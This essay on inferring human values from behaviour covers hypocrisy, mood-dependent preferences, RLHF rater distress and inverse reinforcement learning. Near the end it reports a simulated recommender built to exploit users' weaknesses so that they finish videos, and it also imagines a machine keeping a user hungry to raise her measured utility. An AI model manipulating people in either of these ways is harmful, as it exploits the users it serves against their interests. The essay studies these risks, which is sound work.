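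Or she may be managing her reputation. DeScioli and Kurzban (2009), in *Mysteries of morality*, argue that a theory of morality has to explain why people condemn others as well as why they restrain themselves. In *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2010), Robert Kurzban compared the part of the mind that explains a person's conduct to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression and who needn't know how the decisions were made. Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson argued in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018) that people hide selfish motives from themselves in order to hide them better from everyone else. On this view, the traveller's conduct shows what she values, and her standard serves to make her look good. But she also values the good opinion it brings her, so a machine that booked all the flights she wanted and told her friends about them would not be serving her.

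Or she may want both to travel and to spare the climate, so she would give up a flight she cares little about, but not her only chance to see Bangkok. In that case, neither her standard nor her conduct is a mistake.

| Explanation | What she values | When nobody will know | Offered a private way to bind herself in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness of will | The standard | Breaks it if tempted, with regret | Accepts |
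| Reputation management | What she does, and looking good | Breaks it without regret | Refuses |
| Divided motives | Both | Keeps it when that costs little | Accepts if the price is low enough |

Some experiments come close to the test in the last column. In *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* (2014), people divided money between themselves and someone else. They were willing to let an apparently fair coin decide only if they could fudge the result. Someone who wanted to be fair but feared her own weakness should have preferred a coin she couldn't fudge. The paper concludes that hypocrites are not deceiving themselves, and reports that hypocrisy was more common among people who valued conformity. In related work described in the British Psychological Society's research digest, Mengchen Dong and colleagues found that people who claimed a strong moral character could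 be more prone to double standards, especially if they cared about their reputation.

Batson's experiments partly support the reputation account. Sie reports that when participants knew the other person would learn how they had assigned the tasks, 80% used the coin instead of half, yet they ended up with the better task as often as before. But reputation doesn't easily explain why participants who flipped the coin assigned the tasks fairly when they were alone with a mirror. A defender of the reputation account could reply that seeing one's own face triggers a habitual feeling of being watched. That may be so, but a person who behaves well out of habit when alone is doing something more than advertising their fairness to others.

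The stakes also mattered. When the worse task could bring electric shocks, Sie says that only 30% used the coin and everybody took the better task. This fits divided motives, since being fair now meant risking shocks, but it fits weakness of will just as well, since the temptation was greater. A researcher could test which explanation is right by asking people to commit a month ahead, when the shocks are remote. Many more should choose the fair coin if they are weak-willed, but the delay should make little difference if they have decided that avoiding pain matters more to them than fairness.

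I doubt that one explanation covers everybody. In the 2014 paper, people who held universalist values, which concern the welfare of all, were more likely to act as they said they would. The experimental results are also averages over groups that probably included weak-willed people, careful advertisers and people who wanted two things. The designer has only one traveller, and would have to run the tests on her to learn which explanation fits.

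### Caring about animals and eating them

Many people say that causing animals needless suffering is wrong, but they eat meat from animals that suffered. Suppose the traveller is one of them and orders chicken on the first evening of her holiday.

If she is weak-willed, she would have been glad to choose her meals a week earlier, had the hotel asked, and would have picked the vegetarian ones. If she is managing her reputation, she orders the lentils with vegetarian friends and the chicken when she eats alone, and wouldn't agree to anything that restricted what she ate in private. If her motives are divided, she might pay £3 more for a chicken that had lived outdoors, even if nobody saw the bill, but not £30. One could tell these patterns apart fairly well from a shopping record that showed when she chose and who was with her.

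Brock Bastian and colleagues reported in "Don't Mind Meat?" that people attribute less of a mind to animals they regard as food, and that meat-eaters do this more when reminded that meat involves suffering. FORRT lists one replication, which succeeded. These beliefs are further evidence that meat-eaters care about animals, since someone who didn't care would have no need to think that chickens feel little.

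The economists Nicolas Hestermann, Yves Le Yaouanq and Nicolas Treich built a formal model of this in 2020. In the model, a person likes meat, dislikes animal suffering and wants true beliefs. She is split into an earlier self, who receives news about farms, and a later self, who does the shopping. If the news is bad, the earlier self can pass it on, and the later self may stop buying meat. Or the earlier self can pass on a reassuring but less accurate version. The later self knows this may happen, so she trusts reassuring news less. People who both love meat and care a great deal about animals have the most reason to deceive themselves, and someone who lacks either motive has none, so in this model avoiding a documentary about farms is evidence that a person cares about animals.

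A defender of the reputation account can reply that the traveller may avoid the documentary so that she can tell other people she didn't know. To test this, the designer could offer to tell her about the farm without anyone else finding out that she asked. If she still declines, she is probably protecting her own peace of mind.

Idealisation would normally begin by correcting her factual beliefs, so she would learn how much the chicken suffered. If her will is weak, the correction gives her more reason to stop, and the machine should help her do so. If she only wants to look kind, the correction changes only what she has to hide. If her motives are divided, the result depends on how much suffering she would accept for a chicken dinner. She may never have decided that, because she didn't have to while she believed that chickens feel almost nothing.

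## Wanting different things in different moods

Suppose the traveller's hotel does ask her to choose her dinners in advance. After a large breakfast she ticks the lentils, but at eight in the evening she wants the chicken. She was full when she chose, and now she is hungry. She need not have a hidden motive, and she has learned nothing new about farms since the morning. Preferences that change with mood, appetite or arousal are called state-dependent. When preferences change this way, a designer gets two sincere sets of answers from one person and needs to know whether either is a mistake.

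That depends on what the state has to do with the choice. Hunger makes food more enjoyable, so she is not wrong to want a bigger dinner when she is hungry, just as she is not wrong to want an umbrella when it rains.

Emotions caused by the decision itself are harder to judge. If she is afraid of the flight she is booking, her fear may be good evidence that she would have a miserable journey and should take the train, but it may also come from overestimating how often planes crash. To call the fear an error, the designer has to show that it is out of proportion to the danger. Even then, she may reasonably want to avoid six hours of fear on a safe flight.

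A mood's influence on what someone wants is obviously an error only when the mood is incidental, the psychologists' term for one carried over from something else. If a sad film leads someone to pay £5 more for a suitcase, nothing about the suitcase explains the extra £5. She would probably disown the influence if she learned of it, much as shoppers would not have defended choosing stockings because of where they were placed. The designer can therefore discard it by the buyer's own standards.

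A state such as hunger can be relevant to one choice and irrelevant to another. Researchers who tested the same people hungry and fed found that hunger made them much less willing to wait for food, and that about a quarter of the effect carried over to other rewards. Hunger is a good reason to want lunch sooner, but not to take a smaller sum of money sooner, unless the person needs the money to buy lunch.

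### Snacks chosen a week ahead

Even when the preferences people have in each of two states are reasonable, people in one state make mistakes when they choose for the other. Psychologists call hunger, pain, fear and arousal "hot" states, and call the difficulty of imagining a hot state from a cold one, or the reverse, an empathy gap. After a huge dinner, someone says she will skip breakfast, but the next morning she eats it as usual. Conversely, a hungry shopper buys food she won't want once she has eaten.

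Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, looked for both gaps among 200 employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam. They promised each employee a free snack in a week's time and offered a choice between fruit and something less healthy, such as a chocolate bar or crisps. Some people chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry. Each person also knew at which of those two times the snack would arrive, which made four groups of 50. A week later the researchers came back, claimed to have no record of the earlier choices, and let everyone choose again.

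| When choosing | When eating | Unhealthy snack, chosen a week ahead | Unhealthy snack, chosen on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 42% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

(The last column follows from the share of each group who changed their minds.)

People allowed for how hungry they would be, but not enough. Among those who would be hungry when the snack came, people who chose while full picked unhealthy snacks 22 percentage points less often than people who chose while hungry. Among those who would be full, people who chose while hungry picked them 16 points more often than people who chose while full. These gaps are too close to distinguish in an experiment of this size, so the results give no sign that people predict better when they are calm.

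Read and van Leeuwen used the time of day as a proxy for hunger instead of measuring it, so someone who chooses at half past four may want chocolate because that is when she usually has some. Nobody seems to have directly replicated the experiment, though other researchers have found similar gaps. Ariely and Loewenstein (2006), in *The Heat of the Moment*, mention one with much higher stakes, in which heroin users who had just received a maintenance dose valued an extra dose in a week's time about half as highly as users who were still waiting for theirs.

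The last column shows a larger change, which empathy gaps don't explain. A week ahead, about half of all participants chose an unhealthy snack. On the day, 83% did. The increase appears even among people who were full on both occasions and could have predicted their later appetite from their current one. Read and van Leeuwen think people give extra weight to whatever is immediate. Suppose fruit brings 25 units of benefit at once and 200 later, chocolate brings 100 at once and 100 later, and a person counts everything that isn't immediate at half its value. With the snacks in front of her, chocolate is worth 150 and fruit 125. A week ahead, nothing is immediate, so she halves all four numbers, and fruit is worth 112.5 and chocolate 100. She may know that she will want chocolate on the day and choose fruit in advance to overrule that preference.

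### Projecting the present onto the future

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, put the empathy gap into a formula. They argue that people usually foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how far. If u(c, s) is the utility of consuming c in state s, then

predicted utility = (1 − α) · u(c, future state) + α · u(c, present state)

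where α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 she predicts correctly. At 1 she assumes that she will always feel as she does now.

Suppose a chocolate bar is worth 10 to the traveller when she is hungry and 2 when she is full, fruit is worth 4 in both states, and α is 0.4. While hungry, she chooses a snack for a time when she will be full. She predicts that the chocolate will be worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2, so she chooses it over the fruit and ends up with a snack worth 2 instead of 4. She would have chosen the fruit if α had been below 0.25.

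Now suppose she is full and chooses for a time when she will be hungry. She predicts 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 for the chocolate and takes it, which is the right choice. Her prediction is wrong by 3.2 in both cases, but a designer who sees only her choices would notice the first error and miss the second.

Owning something can be a state too. People usually demand more for an object they own than they would pay for it, which psychologists call the endowment effect. In one experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people who had received a coffee mug wanted $6.37 for it on average, while people without one offered $1.85. Each group then guessed the other's price, with a reward for accuracy. Owners guessed $3.93 and non-owners $4.39. Each guess is a little under halfway from the true price to the guesser's own, which would correspond to an α of about 0.45. These people were predicting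 strangers' prices, but in a related experiment people also underestimated what they themselves would charge once they owned the mug.

Loewenstein and colleagues admit that a single α is too simple, because someone may be good at predicting thirst and bad at predicting addiction. They also mention noise as a possible exception to the rule that people get the direction right, since people expect to get used to it but tend to find it more and more irritating.

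The model predicts that people will buy too many durable goods. Suppose a convertible costs £11,000, lasts 1,000 days and is worth £10 on an average day. Its total benefit is only £10,000, so it is a bad buy. On a sunny day, when driving it would be worth £15, a customer with an α of 0.4 overestimates its total value by 0.4 × 1,000 × £5 = £2,000, so she expects £12,000 of benefit and buys it. She would not buy it on a dull day, but she could come back to the showroom on a sunny one, whereas returning a car is difficult.

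Sales records fit this prediction. Michael Conlin, Ted O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang reported in 2007 that customers were more likely to return winter clothing bought from a catalogue if they had ordered it on a cold day. Ordering on a day 30°F colder raised the return rate by about 4%, for example from 10% to 10.4%. In 2015 Meghan Busse and colleagues found, in records of more than 40 million car sales, that convertibles sold better in unusually warm weather and four-wheel-drive cars sold better after snow. The clothing returns are more direct evidence of a mistake, because those customers reversed their own choice.

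### Answers given while aroused

Ariely and Loewenstein lent laptops to 35 male students at Berkeley and asked what they found attractive, what they would do to obtain sex, and whether they would have unprotected sex. Twenty-four of the men answered both in their ordinary state and while masturbating to erotic pictures, at least a day apart. The answers ran from 0 (no) to 100 (yes). Arousal raised the average from 53 to 77 for whether they could enjoy sex with someone they hated, and from 41 to 69 for whether "just kissing" is frustrating.

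Ariely and Loewenstein treat the calm answers as failed predictions. That seems right for questions about what a man would do on a date, but it fits less well when the question is whether the smell of cigarette smoke is arousing. The averages for that question were 13 and 22, and each answer may have been true when the man gave it. Twelve of the men answered while calm both before and after their aroused session. Their two sets of answers were much the same, so a recent reminder of how arousal felt doesn't seem to have changed their predictions, though 12 people are too few to rule out a modest change.

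Imhoff and Schmidt, in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, point out that the aroused men also had a harder task, because they had to keep up their arousal, report it and switch between parts of the screen, all with one hand. Their answers averaged 53, compared with 36 in the calm sessions. Careless answering would also have moved the average towards the middle of the scale.

To test this, Imhoff and Schmidt played erotic or neutral stories to men and women, 84 in one experiment and 86 in another. People who heard the erotic stories gave higher answers to sexual questions but not to questions about other behaviour that people usually restrain for fear of disapproval, whereas careless answering would have affected both.

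But these results exclude 16 people from the first experiment and 19 from the second, because they were not aroused by the erotic stories or were aroused during the neutral ones. Such exclusions can produce a difference on their own, since people who respond strongly to an erotic story may be more adventurous to begin with. With everyone included, the effects are roughly 0.45 and 0.35 standard deviations, and the second is no longer statistically significant. *Love on the Brain*, a thesis with 91 male and female participants, also found a smaller effect than the original.

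An experiment described in the British Psychological Society's research digest found that pornographic clips made both men and women more willing to consider unprotected sex, but it also excluded participants who were not aroused enough. All of these experiments asked people what they would do without observing what they did, so they support a moderate change in stated intentions but don't show how much behaviour changes.

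### Sad films, sunshine and lottery tickets

*Heart Strings and Purse Strings* (Lerner, Small and Loewenstein, 2004) provides the clearest laboratory evidence on incidental moods. The experimenters made people sad or disgusted and then had them price an unrelated object. There were 199 volunteers, according to the Wall Street Journal (2004). Sad people asked less for an object they owned and put a higher value on one they could acquire, which reversed the endowment effect. Disgusted people set lower prices in both cases, and the endowment effect disappeared. One explanation is that sadness makes people want any kind of change, while disgust makes them want to get rid of what they have and take in nothing new.

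The result for sadness has some later support. Researchers repeated the experiment in a new setting, pooled their result with the original, and estimated an effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Two experiments are few for a meta-analysis, and the first reported estimate of an effect is often too high, so the true effect may well be smaller.

Findings about disgust have replicated less well, at least outside pricing. In *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?*, Kugler, Noussair and Hatch repeated three experiments that had linked disgust to unethical behaviour, with 1,239 participants in total, and found no effect in any of the three. Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2025), in *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over*, raise a wider doubt, because experimenters usually try to produce one emotion at a time, whereas real events tend to produce a more complex reaction.

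In 1983 Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported a telephone survey of 84 people that seemed to show that the weather, by changing people's moods, could distort even their view of their whole lives. According to Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2015), people rated their satisfaction with life at 6.57 out of 10 on sunny days and 4.86 on rainy ones. The difference is about one standard deviation, large enough to make a single interview unreliable.

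The link between current weather and reported life satisfaction has not held up. Among more than a million Americans questioned over five years, most kinds of weather had no relation to life satisfaction, and the rest had very small effects. Feddersen and colleagues used repeated surveys of the same people, so they could compare each person's answers over time. The research-methods blog Data Colada concludes that the existing data are overwhelmingly inconsistent with an effect of current weather. It adds that this doesn't refute the theory behind the original survey, which was that people consult their mood when they judge their lives. A day's bad weather may affect most people's mood too little to change their answers.

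Surprises may have a larger effect. *Unexpected but Incidental Positive Outcomes Predict Real-World Gambling* (Otto et al., 2016) compared lottery sales in New York with local sports results and sunshine. The data covered two years of daily purchases in 174 neighbourhoods, according to Newswise. People gambled more when a local team had won unexpectedly or the sun had shone more than usual. The increase was up to 0.5%, or about $160,000, according to the trade publication The Drop.

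That is two cents for each of 8 million residents. A few people could be gambling far more after a win, but we can't tell from the sales figures. Sunshine might also raise sales by bringing people past the shops, though that would not explain the effect of sport. Otto and Eichstaedt (2018) linked part of the effect to mood, which they measured from the language of 5.2 million public posts. Unexpected results predicted a city's mood, which in turn predicted gambling.

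A designer who interviews the traveller on several ordinary days can therefore expect most incidental moods to have a limited effect on her average answer. But if he interviews her only in the month after a bereavement, her grief will skew the average however many interviews he does.

### Distress among the people who rate AI answers

The raters who supply preferences for RLHF may be in that position if their work distresses them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that prolonged strain could change which answers raters prefer, and that raters working under the same conditions could change in the same direction. Some raters may label disturbing material for safety purposes and then compare chatbots' answers for the same employer. Others may meet disturbing material in the comparisons.

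In this model, each rater assigns a reward to every answer in every state, and the reward model learns from the average of the resulting choices. Suppose calm raters prefer a measured reply to an effusively comforting one 73% of the time, and distressed raters do so 27% of the time. If distressed raters supply a fifth of the labels, this affects the pair in the same way as reversing a fifth of the calm raters' labels at random. The measured reply still ranks first, but by a much smaller margin. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the distortion.

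Temporary changes of state do less harm. Suppose the measured reply's reward advantage is 0 on half of the occasions and 2 on the other half. It then wins about 69% of the time, which gives a fitted difference of 0.8. That is a little below the average of 1, but the measured reply still correctly ranks first.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and an audit method, but offer no data showing that distress has changed any rater's labels. They make five predictions and plan a pilot study of publicly available models to look for a distinctive style of intense emotional validation. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less from preference ranking. They make no claim about how any particular model was trained.

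Even if the pilot finds the style, distress may not be the cause, since calm raters may also like warm replies. A developer could test this more directly by having raters compare the same pairs of answers before and after a shift in which some review disturbing material and others do dull but harmless work. If the distressed group's preferences changed more, the developer would then have to decide whether the new preferences were errors, because a distressed rater may misjudge what most users need but still know what helps a distressed user.

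### Which state has authority

Chocolate is worth 10 to the traveller when she is hungry and 2 when she isn't, while fruit is always worth 4. If the designer averages these values and she is hungry half the time, chocolate scores 6 and beats fruit. If she is hungry a tenth of the time, chocolate scores 2.8 and loses. Either way, the machine brings her the same snack whether or not she is hungry, so it must be wrong in one of the two states.

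The average also assumes that 10 when hungry and 2 when full are on the same scale. Her choices within each state can't establish that, for the same reason they can't establish how her utilities compare with another person's. If the designer divided all her hungry numbers by 10, every choice she makes while hungry would stay the same, but chocolate would have the lower equally weighted average, 1.5 compared with 2.2.

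He could instead give authority to what people want when calm. Most designers will do this without noticing if they interview people in a quiet room. The approach has some merit, because hot states narrow attention to the present, and people who take precautions against themselves usually take them when calm. Ulysses, for example, had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. And when the question is about pressuring a date, few people would let the answers a man gives when aroused overrule the ones he gives when calm.

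But we reject those answers because of the harm to the woman, and a plan to pressure her would be no better if he had made it calmly. When nobody else is at risk, there is less reason to treat the calm self as the expert. In Read and van Leeuwen's study, participants who were full were as bad at choosing for a time when they would be hungry as hungry participants were at choosing for a time when they would be full.

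Illness is a more serious case. In a study that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, healthy people predicted a quality of life of 0.39 on permanent dialysis, where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients reported 0.56. The gap doesn't seem to come from patients using the scale differently, since more precise scales widened it. Healthy people's predictions also moved closer to the patients' figure after they thought about how people adapt. A machine that took the traveller's healthy preferences as final might refuse, on her behalf, a treatment she would later be glad to have.

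Calm can also make it easier to ignore something that matters. If the traveller feels sick while watching a film about a chicken farm, her disgust is about the farm, and she may be taking the suffering seriously for the first time. By the next day she is calm again, perhaps because she has stopped thinking about it. She may have overreacted to the film or underreacted at breakfast, and we can't tell which from how calm she was at the time.

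The remaining option is to let utility depend on the state, so that the machine brings chocolate when she is hungry and fruit when she is full. If she spends equal time in each state, her average utility is 7, compared with 6 if it always brings chocolate. This is clearly best for snacks, provided the machine can tell how she feels. It also avoids the gaps left by keeping only the rankings on which all her states agree. It doesn't settle choices that last through many states, such as whether to have a child or move abroad, because the designer would still have to decide how much weight to give each state.

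It could also lead the machine to manage her appetite. Chocolate is worth 10 to her when she is hungry and nothing is worth more than 4 when she is full, so a machine that maximised these numbers would keep her hungry and feed her chocolate bars too small to fill her up. To prevent this, the designer needs to know which states she wants to be in and how much she would give up to be in them. He can ask her, but her answer may depend on whether she is hungry at the time.

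## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

A designer who can't rely on what the traveller says when she is hungry could watch what she does instead. Inverse reinforcement learning takes this approach, searching for the reward function (a rule that scores outcomes) behind a person's behaviour.

Suppose the designer has watched her long enough to predict what she will do in any situation and mood. He still has to work out which of her choices were mistakes, and he cannot do that by watching her more.

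### Random errors and systematic ones

To get from choices to values, he needs an assumption about how values lead to choices. If he assumes that she always does what is best by her own lights, one slip will ruin the inference. Researchers therefore usually assume Boltzmann rationality, also called noisy rationality. For an action a with utility U(a), the rule is:

P(a) ∝ exp(β · U(a))

∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets how reliable she is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best action. The Bradley–Terry formula is a special case. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes it as still widely used for learning rewards from ratings.

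Random errors average out, as they did when the traveller chose between Cardiff and Bangkok. If a day without cigarettes is worth 1 more to a smoker than a day with them, and β = 1, she will go without on 73% of days, and the designer can recover the difference of 1 from that percentage.

Now suppose a craving adds 3 to the appeal of a cigarette whenever she decides whether to smoke. She smokes on 88% of days, and a designer who assumes noisy rationality will conclude that smoking is worth 2 more to her than not smoking. More days of data only make him more confident. He can't discover the mistake by checking his predictions either, because they are accurate. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) makes this point with the example of a smoker who wishes to quit.

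Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known rewards and known biases, such as short-sightedness or optimism, and tried to recover the rewards from the behaviour. Assuming that a biased person only makes random mistakes could give a worse estimate of her rewards than ignoring her behaviour and keeping the initial guess.

Many everyday failings are systematic in this way. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, an online post, lists several that don't fit the description "true preferences plus noise". People put off tasks they would rather get done, and hold prejudices they don't want. Addicts may want a drug they would never have wanted if they hadn't started taking it.

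### One donor and three sets of values

Suppose a donation costs a woman 4 units, and we measure everything else she cares about in the same units. She gives when somebody is watching and keeps the money when she is alone, rather like some participants in the experiments on hypocrisy. Here are three accounts of what she values.

- Lapse: she values the recipients' gain at 6, whether or not anyone is watching. When she is alone she mistakenly counts it at half, because the recipients are easy to forget.
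- Audience: she values being seen to give at 6 and the recipients' gain at 0. She makes no mistakes.
- Reversal: her values are those of the audience account with every sign reversed, and she always picks the option she values least.

If keeping the money counts as 0, all three accounts fit what she does.

| Account | Value of giving when watched | Value of giving when alone | What she would do without mistakes |
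|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 − 4 = 2 (she sees 3 − 4 = −1) | Give in both cases |
| Audience | 6 − 4 = 2 | 0 − 4 = −4 | Give only when watched |
| Reversal | −2 | 4 | Give only when alone |

Idealising her values means removing her mistakes, so the right way to help her depends on which account is true. Under the lapse account, a machine should help her donate anonymously. Under the audience account, an anonymous donation would only cost her money. Under the reversal account, the machine should also stop her from giving in public.

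Whether her random slips can distinguish the lapse account from the audience account depends on how much she forgets when alone. If she counts the recipients at half, then with β = 1 the lapse account implies that she gives about 27% of the time when alone, and the audience account implies about 2%. If she forgets the recipients completely, giving when alone seems worth −4 to her under both accounts, so they predict the same choices at every level of noise, however much the donation costs her.

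The designer could offer her a private way to commit in advance, as he might with the traveller, but this would help only if he assumes that she sees the recipients more clearly a month ahead than on the day.

Suppose a machine has to decide whether to donate anonymously on her behalf. The donation is worth 2 to her if the lapse account is true and leaves her worse off by 4 if the audience account is true. Ignoring the reversal account, the machine should donate only if it assigns the lapse account a probability above two-thirds. Both accounts predict the same choices, so watching her cannot change their relative probability, and a designer who starts out thinking them equally likely will still think so after a thousand donations.

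### Every reward fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the donor is not a special case. They describe a person as a reward function, which contains what she values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions, with all its errors and biases. An observer sees only her policy, which is what she does in every situation. They assume that he knows this policy perfectly, so their result does not depend on a shortage of data.

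"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that leads from that reward to that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the policy. A donor's behaviour is therefore compatible with loving the recipients, hating them, or caring only about something unrelated to them.

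Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inferring a person's reward from her behaviour. Reward has no natural zero, but this is harmless, and observing a rational person in enough different situations would resolve most other doubts about her reward. Observation is not enough when we don't know how rational she is. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this problem to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be.

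A machine can't be sure of avoiding large losses by being cautious either. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues about machines that receive a corrupted reward. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as it could lose. A machine that makes no assumptions about the planner can't rule that reward function out.

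### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often face a similar problem. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of measurements, and scientists choose a simple one. A planner that ignores its reward looks contrived, so perhaps the designer should choose the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By this measure, three absurd pairs, which they call degenerate, are about as simple as a pair can be.

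| Reward | Planner | What this means for the donor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Produces her behaviour whatever the reward | She wants nothing |
| 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | She never makes a mistake |
| −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | Everything she does is a mistake |

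Running a planner on its reward produces the person's behaviour, so any pair that fits the behaviour also describes it. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each degenerate pair is that shortest description plus a few lines of code, so no other pair can be much simpler.

The reversal account is even easier to construct. If any planner and reward together fit the behaviour, putting a minus sign in front of each leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program only slightly longer. A designer who relies on simplicity therefore can't distinguish what the donor wants from its exact opposite.

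Armstrong and Mindermann fully prove that every reward fits the behaviour, but their results about degenerate and reversed pairs assume that the programming language is "reasonable", meaning that steps such as finding a maximum or changing a sign take only short programs. Without some such condition, someone could invent a language in which the program for the true pair is just "0". There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

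They also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, so that a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. Their arguments for this are only informal. An account of a person that we would accept has to include a lot of detail about her biases. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and apparently do so more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so an account of someone's mistakes includes information about whoever wrote it. Philosophers have looked for a simple recipe for rationality for thousands of years without agreeing on one.

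If the conjecture is false, the designer is not much better off, because the true pair would then only tie with the absurd ones. Tied pairs can still differ by a few bits, which could matter. Under the usual rule that each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, a 20-bit difference makes the simpler pair about a million times more probable a priori. But a different choice of programming language could make the other pair simpler by 20 bits instead.

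Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help either. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This would exclude all three degenerate pairs but not mixtures of them, such as one in which a woman wants nothing on weekdays and, at weekends, wants to do exactly what she does.

In practice, nobody building a machine would take these pairs seriously. We can exclude them by assuming that people want something, sometimes make mistakes, and get what they want more often than they would by chance. The lapse and audience accounts are a more serious problem for a designer, because both are compatible with these assumptions.

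### Assumptions about how people go wrong

The designer has to add a judgement about what counts as a value or an error, because observation alone cannot supply it. Armstrong and Mindermann call this judgement a normative assumption. Other researchers had already begun adding such assumptions. Evans and colleagues, for example, wrote a program that inferred a person's preferences, her false beliefs and one bias together.

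The bias was hyperbolic discounting, a formula for the extra weight people give to immediate rewards, as when they switched from fruit to chocolate when the day came. In one version, a person divides the value of any payment by one plus the number of days she must wait, so $110 tomorrow is worth $55 to her today.

In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice sets out towards a vegetarian café but stops to eat at a doughnut shop she passes near it, although the same chain has a branch closer to where she started. Her behaviour doesn't fit a plan to eat doughnuts, which she could have done at the closer branch, or a plan to eat at the café. An observer who assumes noisy rationality must put this down to chance. Evans and colleagues' program can infer that she preferred the café but failed to foresee the temptation and gave in to it. It can also allow for other explanations, such as that she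 didn't know the closer branch was open.

Evans and colleagues also tested a case in which a fictional walker chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, and 54% of the 50 people who saw the same choices thought she did. The paper reports a margin of error of 7 percentage points, though we would expect about 14 for 50 yes-or-no answers. With either margin, people's answers are compatible with an even split. Even close agreement would show only that the program's assumptions match people's, since the walker had no real preferences to find.

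The program can reach such conclusions because it includes few kinds of planner. It covers people who discount the future but not people who pick what they value least. It also treats the pull of immediate pleasure as part of the planner, and so as a source of error. Someone who thinks it reasonable to live for the moment would treat that pull as a value and interpret Alice's lunch differently.

If an observer knows how a person errs, her errors can reveal more about her values than unbiased choices would. Suppose the designer knows that the donor counts the recipients' gain at half when alone. She gives when watched, so she must value the gain at more than 4. She keeps the money when alone, so half that value must be less than 4, and the full value less than 8. An unbiased donor with the same values would give both times, which would show only that she valued the gain at more than 4.

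Chan and colleagues found the same effect in their simulations. All but one of the biases they tried could reveal more about preferences than perfect rationality did, at the right strength and with enough data. In one simulation, far-sighted drivers merged into traffic in similar ways however much they cared about speed, so an observer learned almost nothing about their preferences. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed tried to overtake instead, and the observer learned roughly half of what there was to know. An observer often didn't need to know exactly how strong a bias was, because getting its type right was enough to do better than assuming noise.

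But Chan and colleagues chose the biases and the rewards themselves. They say they used simulations partly because nobody has independent access to a real person's reward. To check an inference about the donor, an experimenter would already have to know whether the donor cares about the recipients.

### Users with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study a similar problem for a video platform. They assume that the platform sincerely wants to benefit its users but sees only how long they stay. Each user has two selves, one impulsive and one deliberate. An item is worth v on average to the deliberate self until she has had enough, and after each item she wants another with probability q. Her time is worth W per item elsewhere. With probability p, an item hooks the impulsive self, who goes straight on to the next one.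 If she visits the platform at all, then on average

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The last term in each line comes from items she watches after she has had enough.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1, q is 0.8 and p is 0. The average session lasts 5 items and gives her a benefit of 2.5. The platform then changes its videos, and the average session grows to 7 items. If she now stays interested for longer (q is about 0.86), her benefit rises to 3.5. If the videos have only become harder to stop watching (p is 2/3), it falls to 0.5. The platform observes the same average of 7 items in both cases. If it keeps making the videos harder to stop watching, her sessions lengthen and she seems more satisfied, but her benefit reaches zero at 7.5 items, and beyond that she stops visiting.

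Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to tell which kind of change has happened. The platform could ask users how satisfied they are after a session, or check whether fewer people visit as sessions get longer. It could also insert breaks that give the deliberate self a chance to leave. If many users leave as soon as a break begins, they were probably watching against their better judgement.

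Each of these methods assumes that the deliberate self's preferences are the person's actual ones, as Kleinberg and colleagues openly do. This seems reasonable for someone who can't stop watching videos, but it is less clear how to apply it to the donor. If keeping the money is a selfish impulse, the result is something like the lapse account. If giving is an impulse to please whoever is watching, the result is a fourth account, in which she would never give if she made no mistakes. Together, the four accounts cover everything the idealised woman might do: give always, only when watched, only when alone, or never.

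Information about people's errors can also be used to exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a system that recommends one of 1,000 videos each day. Some features of a video matched what a user valued, and others, such as cliffhangers, exploited her weaknesses. A manipulative system, which had full information about the user and was designed only to get her to finish the video, succeeded about 77% of the time. With a helpful system, which always chose the video she would value most, she finished about 46% of the time. On a scale where 0 means doing something else instead, users averaged about −2.4 with the manipulative system and +3 with the helpful one.

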